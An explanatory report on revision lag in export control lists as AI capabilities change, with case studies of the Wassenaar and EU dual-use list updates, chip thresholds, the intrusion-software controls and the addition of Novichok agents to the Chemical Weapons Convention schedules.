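# Can control lists be revised as fast as AI capabilities change?

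## How control lists are revised and what keeping pace would mean

A control list is a legal list of items, defined by technical parameters, that are banned, require a licence or must be declared. Governments use such lists to restrict weapons, the chemicals and equipment that go into them, and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A firm whose product meets a listed description must ask for permission before exporting it. A product that narrowly misses the description can usually be exported freely. In recent years governments have added advanced computing chips to these lists, and some have set legal criteria for which artificial intelligence (AI) models are regulated.

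Control lists need revision because a description written for one generation of products fits the next one badly. *Reforming export control regimes* points out that states built the existing arrangements for tangible goods and slower innovation cycles. AI models, by contrast, are files that developers replace within months. Whether list revision can keep up with them is partly a question of speed, and measuring speed requires a starting point and a standard. People who disagree about whether the law is "too slow" for AI often have different starting points or standards in mind.

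### Items, products and parameters

Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, distinguishes the product a firm exports from the item on the list, which is only a description. The EU's dual-use list, for example, describes imaging cameras with a two-dimensional detector array, based on microbolometer material, that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, rather than listing "infrared cameras" by name. A licensing officer has to decide whether the camera on the application form fits that description, and a customs officer may have to decide again at the border.

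Some entries depend on a single number. On the EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026, rechargeable battery cells of any make or brand need an export licence if they store more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The previous threshold was 350, so a cell that stores 480 no longer needs a licence under this entry.

Evans gives two reasons not to list dangerous products by name. Officials would need an extreme effort to keep such a list current, and a firm could take its product off the list by renaming it. Numerical criteria, such as watt-hours per kilogram, are also less likely than words to change meaning in translation. When officials translated one multilateral entry on unmanned aircraft into Russian, the Russian text also covered model aircraft, and the member states had to agree on a note to exclude them.

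States prefer to control items they can specify clearly. The selection criteria of the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of 42 states that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, include "the ability to make a clear and objective specification of the item". A dangerous item may therefore be a poor candidate for the list if nobody can define it exactly. Members also consider whether an item is available from countries outside the group and whether they can control its export effectively.

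SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that software falls under export controls if a list describes it by technical parameters, or if someone specially designed or modified it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Many AI models serve a wide range of purposes, which makes the "specially designed" test hard to apply, and states already interpret that test differently. Lawmakers who want a numerical threshold have mostly settled on training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The same report acknowledges that a threshold is a sharp cutoff while most risks vary continuously, and that training compute is only a proxy for risk.

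### The four stages of revision lag

Revision lag is the time between the appearance of an uncontrolled item or capability and the day a revised entry binds those it covers. It has four stages: noticing the gap, agreeing on new text, bringing the text into force and implementing it nationally. Delays at each stage have different causes, so a reform that shortens one stage may not shorten the others.

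The first stage is noticing that a list may need to change. Nobody has specific responsibility for this, and Evans found no fixed place where proposals originate. A licensing officer may see that companies keep misreading an entry, a defence ministry may spot a technology that the current definitions miss, or a firm may complain that it needs a licence for something its foreign competitors sell freely. This stage leaves the poorest record of the four because, unlike a formal proposal, an official's first questions about a product generally aren't dated.

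A single government can add an item to its own control list in days, but all the multilateral export control arrangements that Evans examined needed at least a year to agree on new text. Diplomacy is slow, and negotiators also have to decide which characteristics of a product matter and where to set the threshold, each with their own country's industry in mind. Under a consensus rule, one unwilling member can block the change.

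An agreed text becomes legally effective when it enters into force. In the EU, the European Commission adopts the updated list, and the European Parliament and the Council then each have two months to object. Either may extend that period by two months. The Commission adopted the 2026 update on 14 September (Mondaq, *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies*, 2026), and it took effect on 20 November, 67 days later. Treaties have their own rules for this stage, and some let a body change technical provisions without a new ratification.

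National implementation is the last and most uneven stage. Some countries use the Wassenaar lists directly, so a change applies at once. In others, Evans reports, translating the changes into another language or list structure takes almost a year. Norway, which is outside the EU but copies its list, has to amend its own regulation after the EU has finished. Global Affairs Canada states in its export control guide which edition of each international list the guide incorporates. One version combined a Wassenaar list from December 2023 with a June 2023 list from the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, so exporters in Canada were working from lists of different dates.

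The last two stages are sometimes a single step. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) entered into force the day after publication and applied directly in every member state, without national legislation. Wassenaar's secretariat, however, writing in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, describes that group's decisions as politically binding, with implementation left to each state. A Wassenaar decision therefore creates no new legal duty for exporters until national law changes. Because one international decision can produce dozens of different lags, a figure for the lag is incomplete unless it names the jurisdiction.

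### Where the clock starts

The definition above measures the lag from first appearance. Other starting points are defensible and give very different answers. In an invented example, a new device goes on sale in January 2020, and someone first misuses it in January 2022. A government formally proposes listing it in March 2023, and the new entry binds exporters in March 2024. The lag is 50 months counted from appearance, 26 from misuse and 12 from the proposal. All three figures are correct, so a defender of the system and a critic could each cite the one that suits their case.

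Counting from the proposal is most convenient because its date is usually on file, and most published durations start there. Evans's "at least one year" for a Wassenaar change runs from the beginning of a proposal to its implementation. Such a figure leaves out the time it takes to notice that a list needs changing, so it is best read as a lower bound on the lag.

Counting from first misuse leaves out any delay before the harm occurs, so a list revised the day after a disaster would have a lag of one day. This measure also has some appeal, though, because a product that nobody abuses may need no control.

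The date of first appearance may be secret or disputed. A laboratory can hold a new compound for years before outsiders learn of it, and an AI developer can use a model internally before selling access to it. For AI models, the date of public release is the practical choice, but it makes the lag look shorter than it is when a developer has already used the capability privately.

A measure of how far control lists lag behind AI capabilities has to define the end of the lag as carefully as its start. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a comparable measure for robots that run on general AI models. It separates the time it takes to see an effect from the time institutions take to respond once they have verified it. Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as a response, which seems right, but does count the opening of a formal regulatory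 review. That would be too generous for control lists, because exporters may still ship during the review.

### Four meanings of keeping pace

Suppose a government measures its revision lag at fourteen months. Whether that is fast enough depends on what has to happen in that time, and there are at least four possibilities.

The strictest is that the revised entry must bind before the next leading model appears. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and under this standard every new one sets a new deadline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the failure as an inequality:

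τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>

Here τ<sub>capability</sub> is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ<sub>response</sub> is the time needed to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If the first is shorter than the second, the next change arrives before the response to the last one is in place. According to the paper, this does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Counting releases per revision cycle overstates the problem because a new model that adds nothing dangerous needs no new list entry.

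Measuring from launch dates can also understate how fast capabilities change, because a model can become more capable after its release. Elicitation means getting more capability out of an existing model through prompts, tools, the software around it, more computing power at the time of use, or light further training. With enough elicitation, users may bring an old model up to a level that a list was meant to restrict, and there will be no launch date to measure from.

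Under a second standard, a revision must take legal effect before the listed capability reaches open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This deadline is firmer than the others because nobody can recall weights after release, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. Many export control rules also exempt software "in the public domain", which would seem to include freely downloadable weights, so a late entry may have little left to control.

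The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading open-weight models less than one year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) has them catching up in "only a few months". Both estimates concern capability in general. A list entry would have to name a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, and the gap for that skill could be wider or narrower. Still, if a multilateral revision takes at least a year from proposal to implementation, it would come too late for a gap of less than a year, even if officials noticed the gap on the first day. A national list that a government can amend in days might still be amended in time.

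The third standard is less strict, requiring only that the revision bind before a loophole is in wide use. An unlisted product that three specialists know about is a different problem from one in every trading company's catalogue, and a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted items because of their purpose, end use or user, may be enough to deal with the specialists until the list is revised. This standard is probably the closest to how export control officials think about their own work. It is also the easiest to meet only in appearance, because an authority that cannot see a loophole being used will conclude that hardly anyone is using it. Liu makes the same point about robots, arguing that a quick response to the deployments officials can see means little if reporting covers only a small share of them. The problem is worse for software than for hardware because, according to SIPRI, intangible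 transfers are much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods.

Under the fourth standard, an entry keeps pace if it is drafted well enough that it seldom needs revision. Evans includes a version of this among the requirements for a good definition, which should be general enough to hold for at least as long as it takes to modify the lists. An entry that stays useful for five years can tolerate a two-year revision lag, but one that stays useful for only six months cannot. A slow system with durable entries may therefore do better than a fast one whose entries soon go out of date.

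Broad entries last longer, but they bring in more licence applications and leave more to licensing officers' judgement. Narrow entries make it clear to firms what is controlled, but officials must keep updating them, and a very precise description can amount to a blueprint for the thing it is supposed to restrict. Entries for AI can only be so broad because, in SIPRI's view, controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and commercial trade.

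A revision can meet one of these standards and fail another. One that takes eight months might come too late for two frontier releases but still take effect before the capability appears in an open-weight model. People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the revision succeeded.

### Lag in both directions

A control list that is revised slowly misses new dangers and goes on restricting things that have become ordinary. The EU's 2026 update corrected both faults. It raised the battery threshold from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram and dropped the entries for underwater vision and lighting systems, but it tightened the control on automated machines that build DNA and RNA chains. That control now covers machines able to make continuous chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500.

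Old entries can stay on control lists for decades. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began a full review of its lists in 2010, one had been largely unchanged since the 1970s, and members had pointed out that some of its parameters were no longer relevant. Outdated entries burden firms, which apply for licences that protect nobody, and the officials who process the applications. They also harm security if those officials have less time for the cases that matter.

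Gaps in a control list are more dangerous than obsolete entries, but they probably take longer to notice. Proposals to remove an item often start with companies that are losing sales because of the controls and so have good reason to complain. Proposals to add one come mostly from governments, frequently from defence ministries, since a firm earning money from a gap has good reason to keep quiet about it.

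A training-compute threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary commercial models exceed the threshold, and their developers take on duties meant for exceptional models. Elicitation can also raise a model below the threshold to the level of capability that the threshold was supposed to identify. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

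## The Wassenaar Arrangement's annual list update

An international entry for AI models would most naturally go on the dual-use list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already covers electronics, computers and information security. Its members revise the list once a year. The EU then copies the changes into binding law through publicly recorded steps, so anyone can time most of the process to the day.

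### One yearly cycle

Wassenaar began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, a Cold War committee through which Western states kept strategic technology from the Soviet Union. Its members now include Russia, Ukraine, the United States, India and every EU country except Cyprus. China has never applied to join, according to a diplomatic source in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

Each cycle starts with national proposals to add, change or delete entries. Government specialists then meet as the Experts Group, usually in sessions between spring and autumn, to debate wording and thresholds. Between sessions they take revised drafts home for comment from ministries and sometimes companies. The remaining proposals go to the plenary, which meets in Vienna in December.

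The plenary adopts changes by consensus, so if any of the other 41 states objects to a proposal, the state that made it can't try again until the next cycle. The group takes its decisions in December, so a proposal that misses one plenary normally has to wait another year.

Members and some non-members then write Wassenaar decisions into national law. The diplomat quoted by The Star said many countries outside the group had adopted the same list. China has taken some of its drone controls from it. Therefore, when an entry is added to the Wassenaar list late, non-members that copy the list also adopt it late.

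### From Vienna to the Official Journal

The 2025 plenary met on 3 and 4 December. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant.

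These changes became EU law 351 days later. The previous year's changes took 345 days, counting from the date on the Wassenaar list that the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites as its source. Annex I is the EU's common list of dual-use items.

| Step | 2025 update | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar decision or list date | 5 December 2024 | 4 December 2025 |
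| Commission adopts the EU text | 8 September 2025 (277 days later) | 14 September 2026 (284 days later) |
| Official Journal publishes it | 14 November 2025 (67 days later) | 19 November 2026 (66 days later) |
| New list takes effect | 15 November 2025 (1 day later) | 20 November 2026 (1 day later) |
| Total | 345 days | 351 days |

The adoption and publication dates for 2025 come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). For 2026, *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the trade software company AEB, gives the same publication and effective dates as the National Law Review.

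Most of the time passes before the Commission adopts anything, although drafting starts early. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), a register of EU documents sent to Vienna, lists a working document dated 25 January 2026, 52 days after the plenary. National officials discussed it in Brussels two days later. A revised version followed on 16 April, and the officials met again on 21 April, 146 days before adoption.

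The 2025 record explains some of the equivalent gap. According to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), officials sent the papers to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted the member states' coordination group on 12 June. The Commission adopted the regulation 88 days after that consultation, with the summer holidays in between.

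Translation must also be part of the work. The EU replaces the whole annex each time rather than amending single lines, and the 2025 version filled about 250 pages of the Official Journal in each official language. The European Commission later had to correct eight language versions of the regulation. In the Swedish text, the 2025 update had introduced the wrong type of filter into an entry on chipmaking equipment, which changed what the entry legally controlled.

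Parliamentary scrutiny is shorter and more predictable. Across the six list updates the European Commission adopted from 2021 to 2025, the gap between adoption and publication ranged from 63 to 91 days. By contrast, when the Commission removed Russia from the EU's general export authorisations in 2022, it adopted the act on 3 May and the Official Journal published it the next day. The regulation has an urgent procedure for removing destinations, but not for ordinary additions to the list.

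The EU's 351 days are therefore mostly preparation, which its institutions could choose to shorten. But even if the EU implemented changes instantly, they would first have to go through months of negotiation and wait for the December plenary. During those 351 days alone, leading AI companies replaced their best models more than once.

The same wait applied to goods that members had agreed to release. The National Law Review reports that, for certain industrial lasers with a fixed wavelength and a continuous beam, the 2026 update raised the general limit for single-mode models from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Multimode models, whose beams are harder to focus tightly, now need a licence above 3 kilowatts. Their old limit was 2 kilowatts, or 1 if the laser turned more than 18% of its electrical input into light. Some industrial multimode lasers with lower beam quality are now exempt up to 40 kilowatts.

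A manufacturer of a 1.8-kilowatt single-mode laser with a wide spectral bandwidth thus still needed EU export licences for almost a year after all 42 governments had agreed to drop the requirement. The relaxed battery threshold entered EU law in the same way. The full lag is surely longer, because these delays include only the time after the agreement.

Relaxing an entry can take as much care as adding one. Members kept the 500-watt limit for single-mode lasers with a very narrow bandwidth and created a new intermediate category at 1.5 kilowatts. They probably did this because engineers can combine narrow-band beams into a much more powerful weapon.

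### Russian vetoes and the EU's own entries

The yearly cycle works only for changes that every member will accept. Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Akin in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which reviews 2025, reports that Russia vetoed several additions but that the export control groups still managed incremental updates. The European Commission attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to difficulties in reaching agreement "as a result of the behaviour of Russia".

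Outsiders cannot check how many proposals Russia blocked, because the negotiations are confidential and the plenary chair's statement does not mention any veto. But the 2025 results fit the pattern SIPRI describes. The chair listed clarifications and removals, and most of the relaxations in the 2026 EU list came from decisions by the international groups, while most of the new controls did not. The main exceptions were the Australia Group's decisions to tighten the limit on DNA synthesisers and to add a chemical-weapons precursor. A veto used mainly against additions makes the list drift towards fewer controls, even while members keep meeting and publishing updates.

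Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international groups or by ratifying treaties. If Wassenaar agreed no new controls, the Commission seemed to have none to add. In a January 2024 White Paper, the Commission proposed that member states confirm among themselves the controls that the veto had blocked. It would then treat those confirmations as the commitments that the article requires.

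All 27 states gave the first such confirmation on 23 May 2025. The EU's 2025 update then introduced the "500 series", entries that exist only on the EU list and include controls on quantum computers and very powerful chips. Additions under a second set of commitments, made on 15 April 2026, included technology for developing gas turbine compressors and equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips.

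The legal basis depends on a generous reading of Article 17(1). The regulation refers to commitments that states accept as members of a group, and the Commission takes this to include commitments that the group never adopted. Cyprus, which is not a Wassenaar member, also had to accept these commitments. Still, the method needed no new legislation, and the governments that might have objected had all agreed.

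The 2025 entries took effect 176 days after the member states confirmed them, and the 2026 entries took 219 days. That is much faster than a normal Wassenaar change, but the comparison overstates the EU's speed because governments had already discussed many of these items in Wassenaar. The EU avoided Russia's veto, but it still needed unanimity, now among 27 states instead of 42, and it still published the 500 series in the same annual update as everything else. The Commission can issue updates more often, and it adopted two in 2023, in February and September.

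France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering some emerging technologies without waiting for Wassenaar, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, which warns that the lists differ in wording and coverage. The EU partly addresses this by publishing the lists together, which allows any member state to require a licence for items on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Member states do not have to do this, so a firm in one country can still be free to sell what a neighbouring country restricts.

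Russia's objections did little to protect its access to EU exports. EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of anything on the common dual-use list, with some exceptions, so each item the EU adds on its own falls under that ban the same day.

### Three years behind the American chip rule

The chip entries allow a direct comparison between the European route and a government acting alone. Both the EU and the United States measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which reflects peak computing power, and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant chip area. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its 2022 chip controls, partly to cover chips that manufacturers had designed to fall just outside them. The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, and its main entry covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their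 performance density was at least 5.92.

The EU's first entry, in force from November 2025, covered only chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The 2026 update added chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a density of at least 5.92, provided they are designed for data centres. The 1,600 and 5.92 thresholds match the American ones, and the new entry took effect three years and three days after the American rule.

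One example is Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip released in 2020 that many AI developers used to train models. Its published specifications give a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0, so the EU's 2025 entry did not cover it. It came under the common list only in November 2026, more than six years after its launch. The American and European controls still differ. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a large area can meet the American threshold but neither European one. The United States also has a lower tier for weaker data-centre chips, and the EU's 2026 additions have no equivalent.

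Procedure explains only part of the three-year delay. The leading designers of these chips are American, so European governments had less reason to hurry, and some may have preferred to see how the US rule worked. But the EU also had no agreed method of listing the chips for all its members until it found a way around the Russian veto. Once the governments accepted the 2026 commitments, the remaining steps took about seven months.

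### Intrusion software: eight years to repair an entry

Wassenaar's members all agreed on its best-known attempt to control a software capability, but the text turned out to cover far more than they had intended.

In December 2013 the plenary added controls related to "intrusion software". Journalists and researchers had found European companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the new entries were meant to bring those sales under licensing. Drafters defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified either to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections, and to extract or alter data or make a program run externally supplied instructions. The controls applied to the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. Drafters left the software itself uncontrolled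 so that a victim carrying an infected laptop across a border would not be exporting a controlled item.

The drafters considered legitimate users and excluded debuggers and reverse engineering tools, for example, from the definition of intrusion software. But someone who finds a flaw in a program usually has to explain how to exploit it before the manufacturer can fix it, and under the entry on technology, that explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software.

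The EU applied the 2013 text from 31 December 2014, almost 13 months after the plenary. The US Commerce Department published a proposed rule for comment on 20 May 2015. The rule would require a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that included or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the manufacturer.

Hundreds of security companies and researchers objected. A team with staff in several countries might have needed licences to discuss an ongoing attack. The same problem could arise within one office, because American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. Companies that sell tools for testing their customers' defences feared officials would treat those tools as spyware.

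The department did not adopt the proposal. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text, but they did not resolve the main complaint at that year's plenary. In December 2017 members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to cyber incidents, and to narrow the software entry to tools for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering intrusion software. The Commerce Department published its own rule on 21 October 2021, with a new licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. After a postponement, the rule took effect on 7 March 2022.

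From the first plenary decision to that date was 99 months. A rough division is possible because the same institutions handled ordinary entries at the same time:

| Period | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to US proposal, May 2015 | 17.5 months | Procedure |
| US proposal to revised text, December 2017 | 30.5 months | Repair |
| First 10.5 months after the revised text | 10.5 months | Procedure |
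| Remaining time to US rule, October 2021 | 36 months | Mostly repair |
| US rule to effect, March 2022 | 4.5 months | Procedure |

The 10.5 months in the third row is how long the United States took to implement other changes from the same 2017 plenary. On this count, procedure accounts for about a third of the delay and repair for the other two-thirds. During the 36 months, officials had to design a licence exception that would not repeat the mistakes of 2015, but the department also had other priorities, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that time to attribute to each.

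Opinions differ on whether the 2013 Wassenaar text or the US proposal to implement it was badly drafted. The technology entry came from Wassenaar, and the members' decision to amend it in 2017 is hard to explain unless they accepted that it was too broad. An American exception alone could not have helped a researcher whose own government required a licence. Defenders of the 2013 text can point out that the EU put it into force on time and that the US proposal was unusually strict. Much of the American reaction concerned the licensing policy, which the US government had written.

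Consulting security researchers early would probably have saved more time than a faster procedure. Those who understood the problem were easy to find, and they identified it within weeks of the US proposal. By then, more than forty states had agreed on the wording and could change it only by consensus.

Technology entries seem to cause this kind of trouble repeatedly. When the EU listed quantum computers in 2025, its general entry on computer technology also covered the know-how for developing, producing or using them. The 2026 update removed that know-how from the entry but kept controls on technology for specific components such as qubit devices. The EU made the correction in about a year, partly because it had written the entry outside Wassenaar and did not need Russia's agreement.

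### AI models and the current list

Neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU's common list has an entry for AI models or their trained parameters. The 2025 and 2026 additions concern chips and the machines that make them. An older entry on "neural computers" covers hardware that imitates neurons, not a model running on ordinary processors.

The intrusion-software entries come closest to covering an AI capability. A program built specifically to generate intrusion software could meet the description even if it relies on a language model. A general-purpose model that can write the same code would probably fall outside it because it was not "specially designed" for that purpose. An entry broad enough to include general-purpose models would recreate the problem of 2015 on a larger scale, since defenders also use such models to find flaws.

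Wassenaar's selection criteria are another obstacle because they include availability outside the group. Members can also reduce or remove controls when software enters the public domain. China is not a member, so if a Chinese developer had already released a model with the capability in question, a state opposed to listing it would have an argument from the group's own criteria, in addition to any veto.

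Members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026. At the pace of the last two cycles, an AI entry adopted there would start to bind EU exporters around November 2027.

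## Adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention

A Wassenaar entry on AI would need the consent of every member, including Russia. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members, a state can delay a change to the lists of chemicals but can't veto it. Members also don't have to ratify these changes. The treaty bans chemical weapons based on their purpose, so using a poison as a weapon is illegal even if the poison isn't on any list.

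The treaty calls its lists schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or weapon ingredients, and has the strictest rules. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations about these chemicals and inspects the sites that handle them.

In November 2019, members agreed to add the Soviet-designed nerve agents known as Novichoks to the schedules. The OPCW's head confirmed that this was the first update to the schedules, according to Kimball in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. It was still the only one when Kelle reviewed the episode in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022).

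### The procedure and its deadlines

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass a special conference with no state voting against it, and then be ratified by every state that voted for it. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV provide a simpler route for changing the schedules. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects in time, the change counts as approved. This is a form of tacit acceptance, which some other treaties also use.

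The table compares the deadlines with what happened to the Novichok proposal that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted on 16 October 2018.

| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receipt | 59 days |
| Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 90 days |
| Members may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia objected on day 85 |
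| If anyone objects, the Conference of all members decides | Its next session | 232 days after the objection |
| Director-General notifies members | No fixed limit | 13 days |
| Change enters into force | 180 days after notification, unless the Council or Conference sets another period | 180 days |

The first two steps run at the same time, so an uncontested change can take 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, plus a few days for sending and acknowledging documents. The Council can speed this up by making its recommendation early and proposing a shorter wait at the end. The 90 days for objections is the only long period that is fixed.

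The Novichok change took 600 days from proposal to legal force. Without the objection, it would have entered into force around 11 October 2019, about a year after the proposal and eight months earlier than it did. The EU needs a similar time, about a year, just to copy a Wassenaar decision that governments have already negotiated.

### From rumour to proposal

Soviet scientists began developing Novichoks in the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. Proposing them for the schedules could have exposed intelligence sources and revealed to other countries which chemicals to study. The original Schedule 1 therefore left out some of the most dangerous agents known to governments, and a faster procedure would not have prevented this.

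Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, made the agents' chemical structures public in a book in 2008 or 2009. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked at the subject in 2011 but could not confirm that the published structures were the real agents, partly because publications contradicted each other. No state proposed adding the agents to the Convention at the time.

On 4 March 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement. In April, OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. At the end of June, two people in nearby Amesbury were exposed to the same agent from a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

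Guatemala asked about changing the schedules at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But only a member state can start the procedure, and Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, writes that the states calling for action did not fully appreciate this. The Director-General instead asked the advisory board to review the new agents, and in July the board recommended considering a change. The formal proposal came more than three months later, 195 days after Guatemala's question.

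### Russia's counter-proposal and the bargain

Russia submitted its own five-part proposal at the end of November 2018. Two parts covered a small subset of the agents in the joint proposal, and a third added one related compound. The fourth covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

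On 14 January 2019 the Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the Council declined to recommend the Russian package, mainly because the OPCW's staff had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the January decision and Burundi to the February one, which sent both proposals to the Conference in November.

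Russia's technical complaints about the joint proposal were that some of the chemicals it covered might not be very toxic and that two families might not be enough. The first complaint reflects how broadly the families were drafted. Each family has a fixed core and several positions where different chains of atoms can attach. Kelle multiplies the options at each position and gets about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible molecules, not counting ring-shaped variants. Russia's versions of the same two families contained seven molecules in total.

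Russia wanted to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the fifth group, and members could then approve everything else. They adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, with "one fall of the gavel", according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Schedule 1 now included the agent used in Salisbury and the American-researched carbamates.

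The voting rules probably helped. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Russia could expect to lose a vote on the Salisbury agent, but a deal would get most of its own proposal adopted. In Wassenaar, any one state can block a change, so a state in Russia's position has much less reason to settle.

The bargain also left a gap, because the Conference accepted Russia's text for the third item, and that text named one compound instead of a family. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that close relatives of that compound remained unlisted, as did another family from Mirzayanov's book. In August, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok that was on none of the schedules, even though two of the four new entries covered hundreds of billions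 of molecules. The agent combined features of the newly listed chemicals. There is no evidence that anyone chose it because it was unlisted.

### How long the revision took

The schedules changed for all member states on 7 June 2020, but governments still had to update their national rules.

| Counted from | To treaty change, 7 June 2020 | To US rule, 7 January 2021 | To Canadian import control, 24 June 2022 |
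|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the structures, 2008–09 | About 11 years | About 12 years | About 13 years |
| Salisbury attack, 4 March 2018 | 826 days | 1,040 days | 1,573 days |
| Formal proposal, 16 October 2018 | 600 days | 814 days | 1,347 days |

The eleven-year figure overstates how long the procedure takes, because nobody had used the procedure for most of that time. The figure is closer to the full revision lag but still too short, because Soviet chemists first made the agents decades earlier.

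Canada had sponsored the joint proposal, but parts of its own law were among the slower to change. It announced in March 2020 that it would bring the agents under its chemical weapons act, as WorldECR's *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list* (2020) reported. It extended its export controls to them in July 2021 and its import controls eleven months later. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the day the treaty change entered into force for Canada, but does not explain why this differs from 7 June 2020.

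The Canadian government blamed delays in updating its export list on limited resources, the parliamentary calendar and competing priorities. In Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2021), it acknowledged that implementing international commitments could take years. Under the same order, later updates to the international lists now take effect in Canada 30 days after officials publish a new edition of the export guide. The import list still needs a new regulation for each update.

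These national delays probably did little harm. Only two bodies in Canada, both part of the federal government, were licensed to hold Schedule 1 chemicals, according to Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List* (2022). In the United States, the newly listed chemicals already needed export licences under the rules for military goods. A similar delay would matter more for a product that thousands of firms sell.

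### What was already illegal

Novichoks were illegal as weapons before they were added to the schedules. Article II of the CWC defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided their types and quantities suit those purposes. Lawyers and diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. The schedules state that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

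The criterion is a catch-all clause in the treaty's central ban. Water treatment plants everywhere use chlorine, for example, and it is on no schedule, but a state that releases it to injure people is using a chemical weapon. The ban also covered the chemical used to poison Skripal, even though it was unlisted at the time.

Listing the new chemicals added reporting and inspection requirements. Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments had to report transfers of these chemicals between member states from 7 June 2020 and declare by 2 October any work with them planned for 2021. Facilities not previously declared became subject to an initial inspection. Laboratories making less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration and routine inspection.

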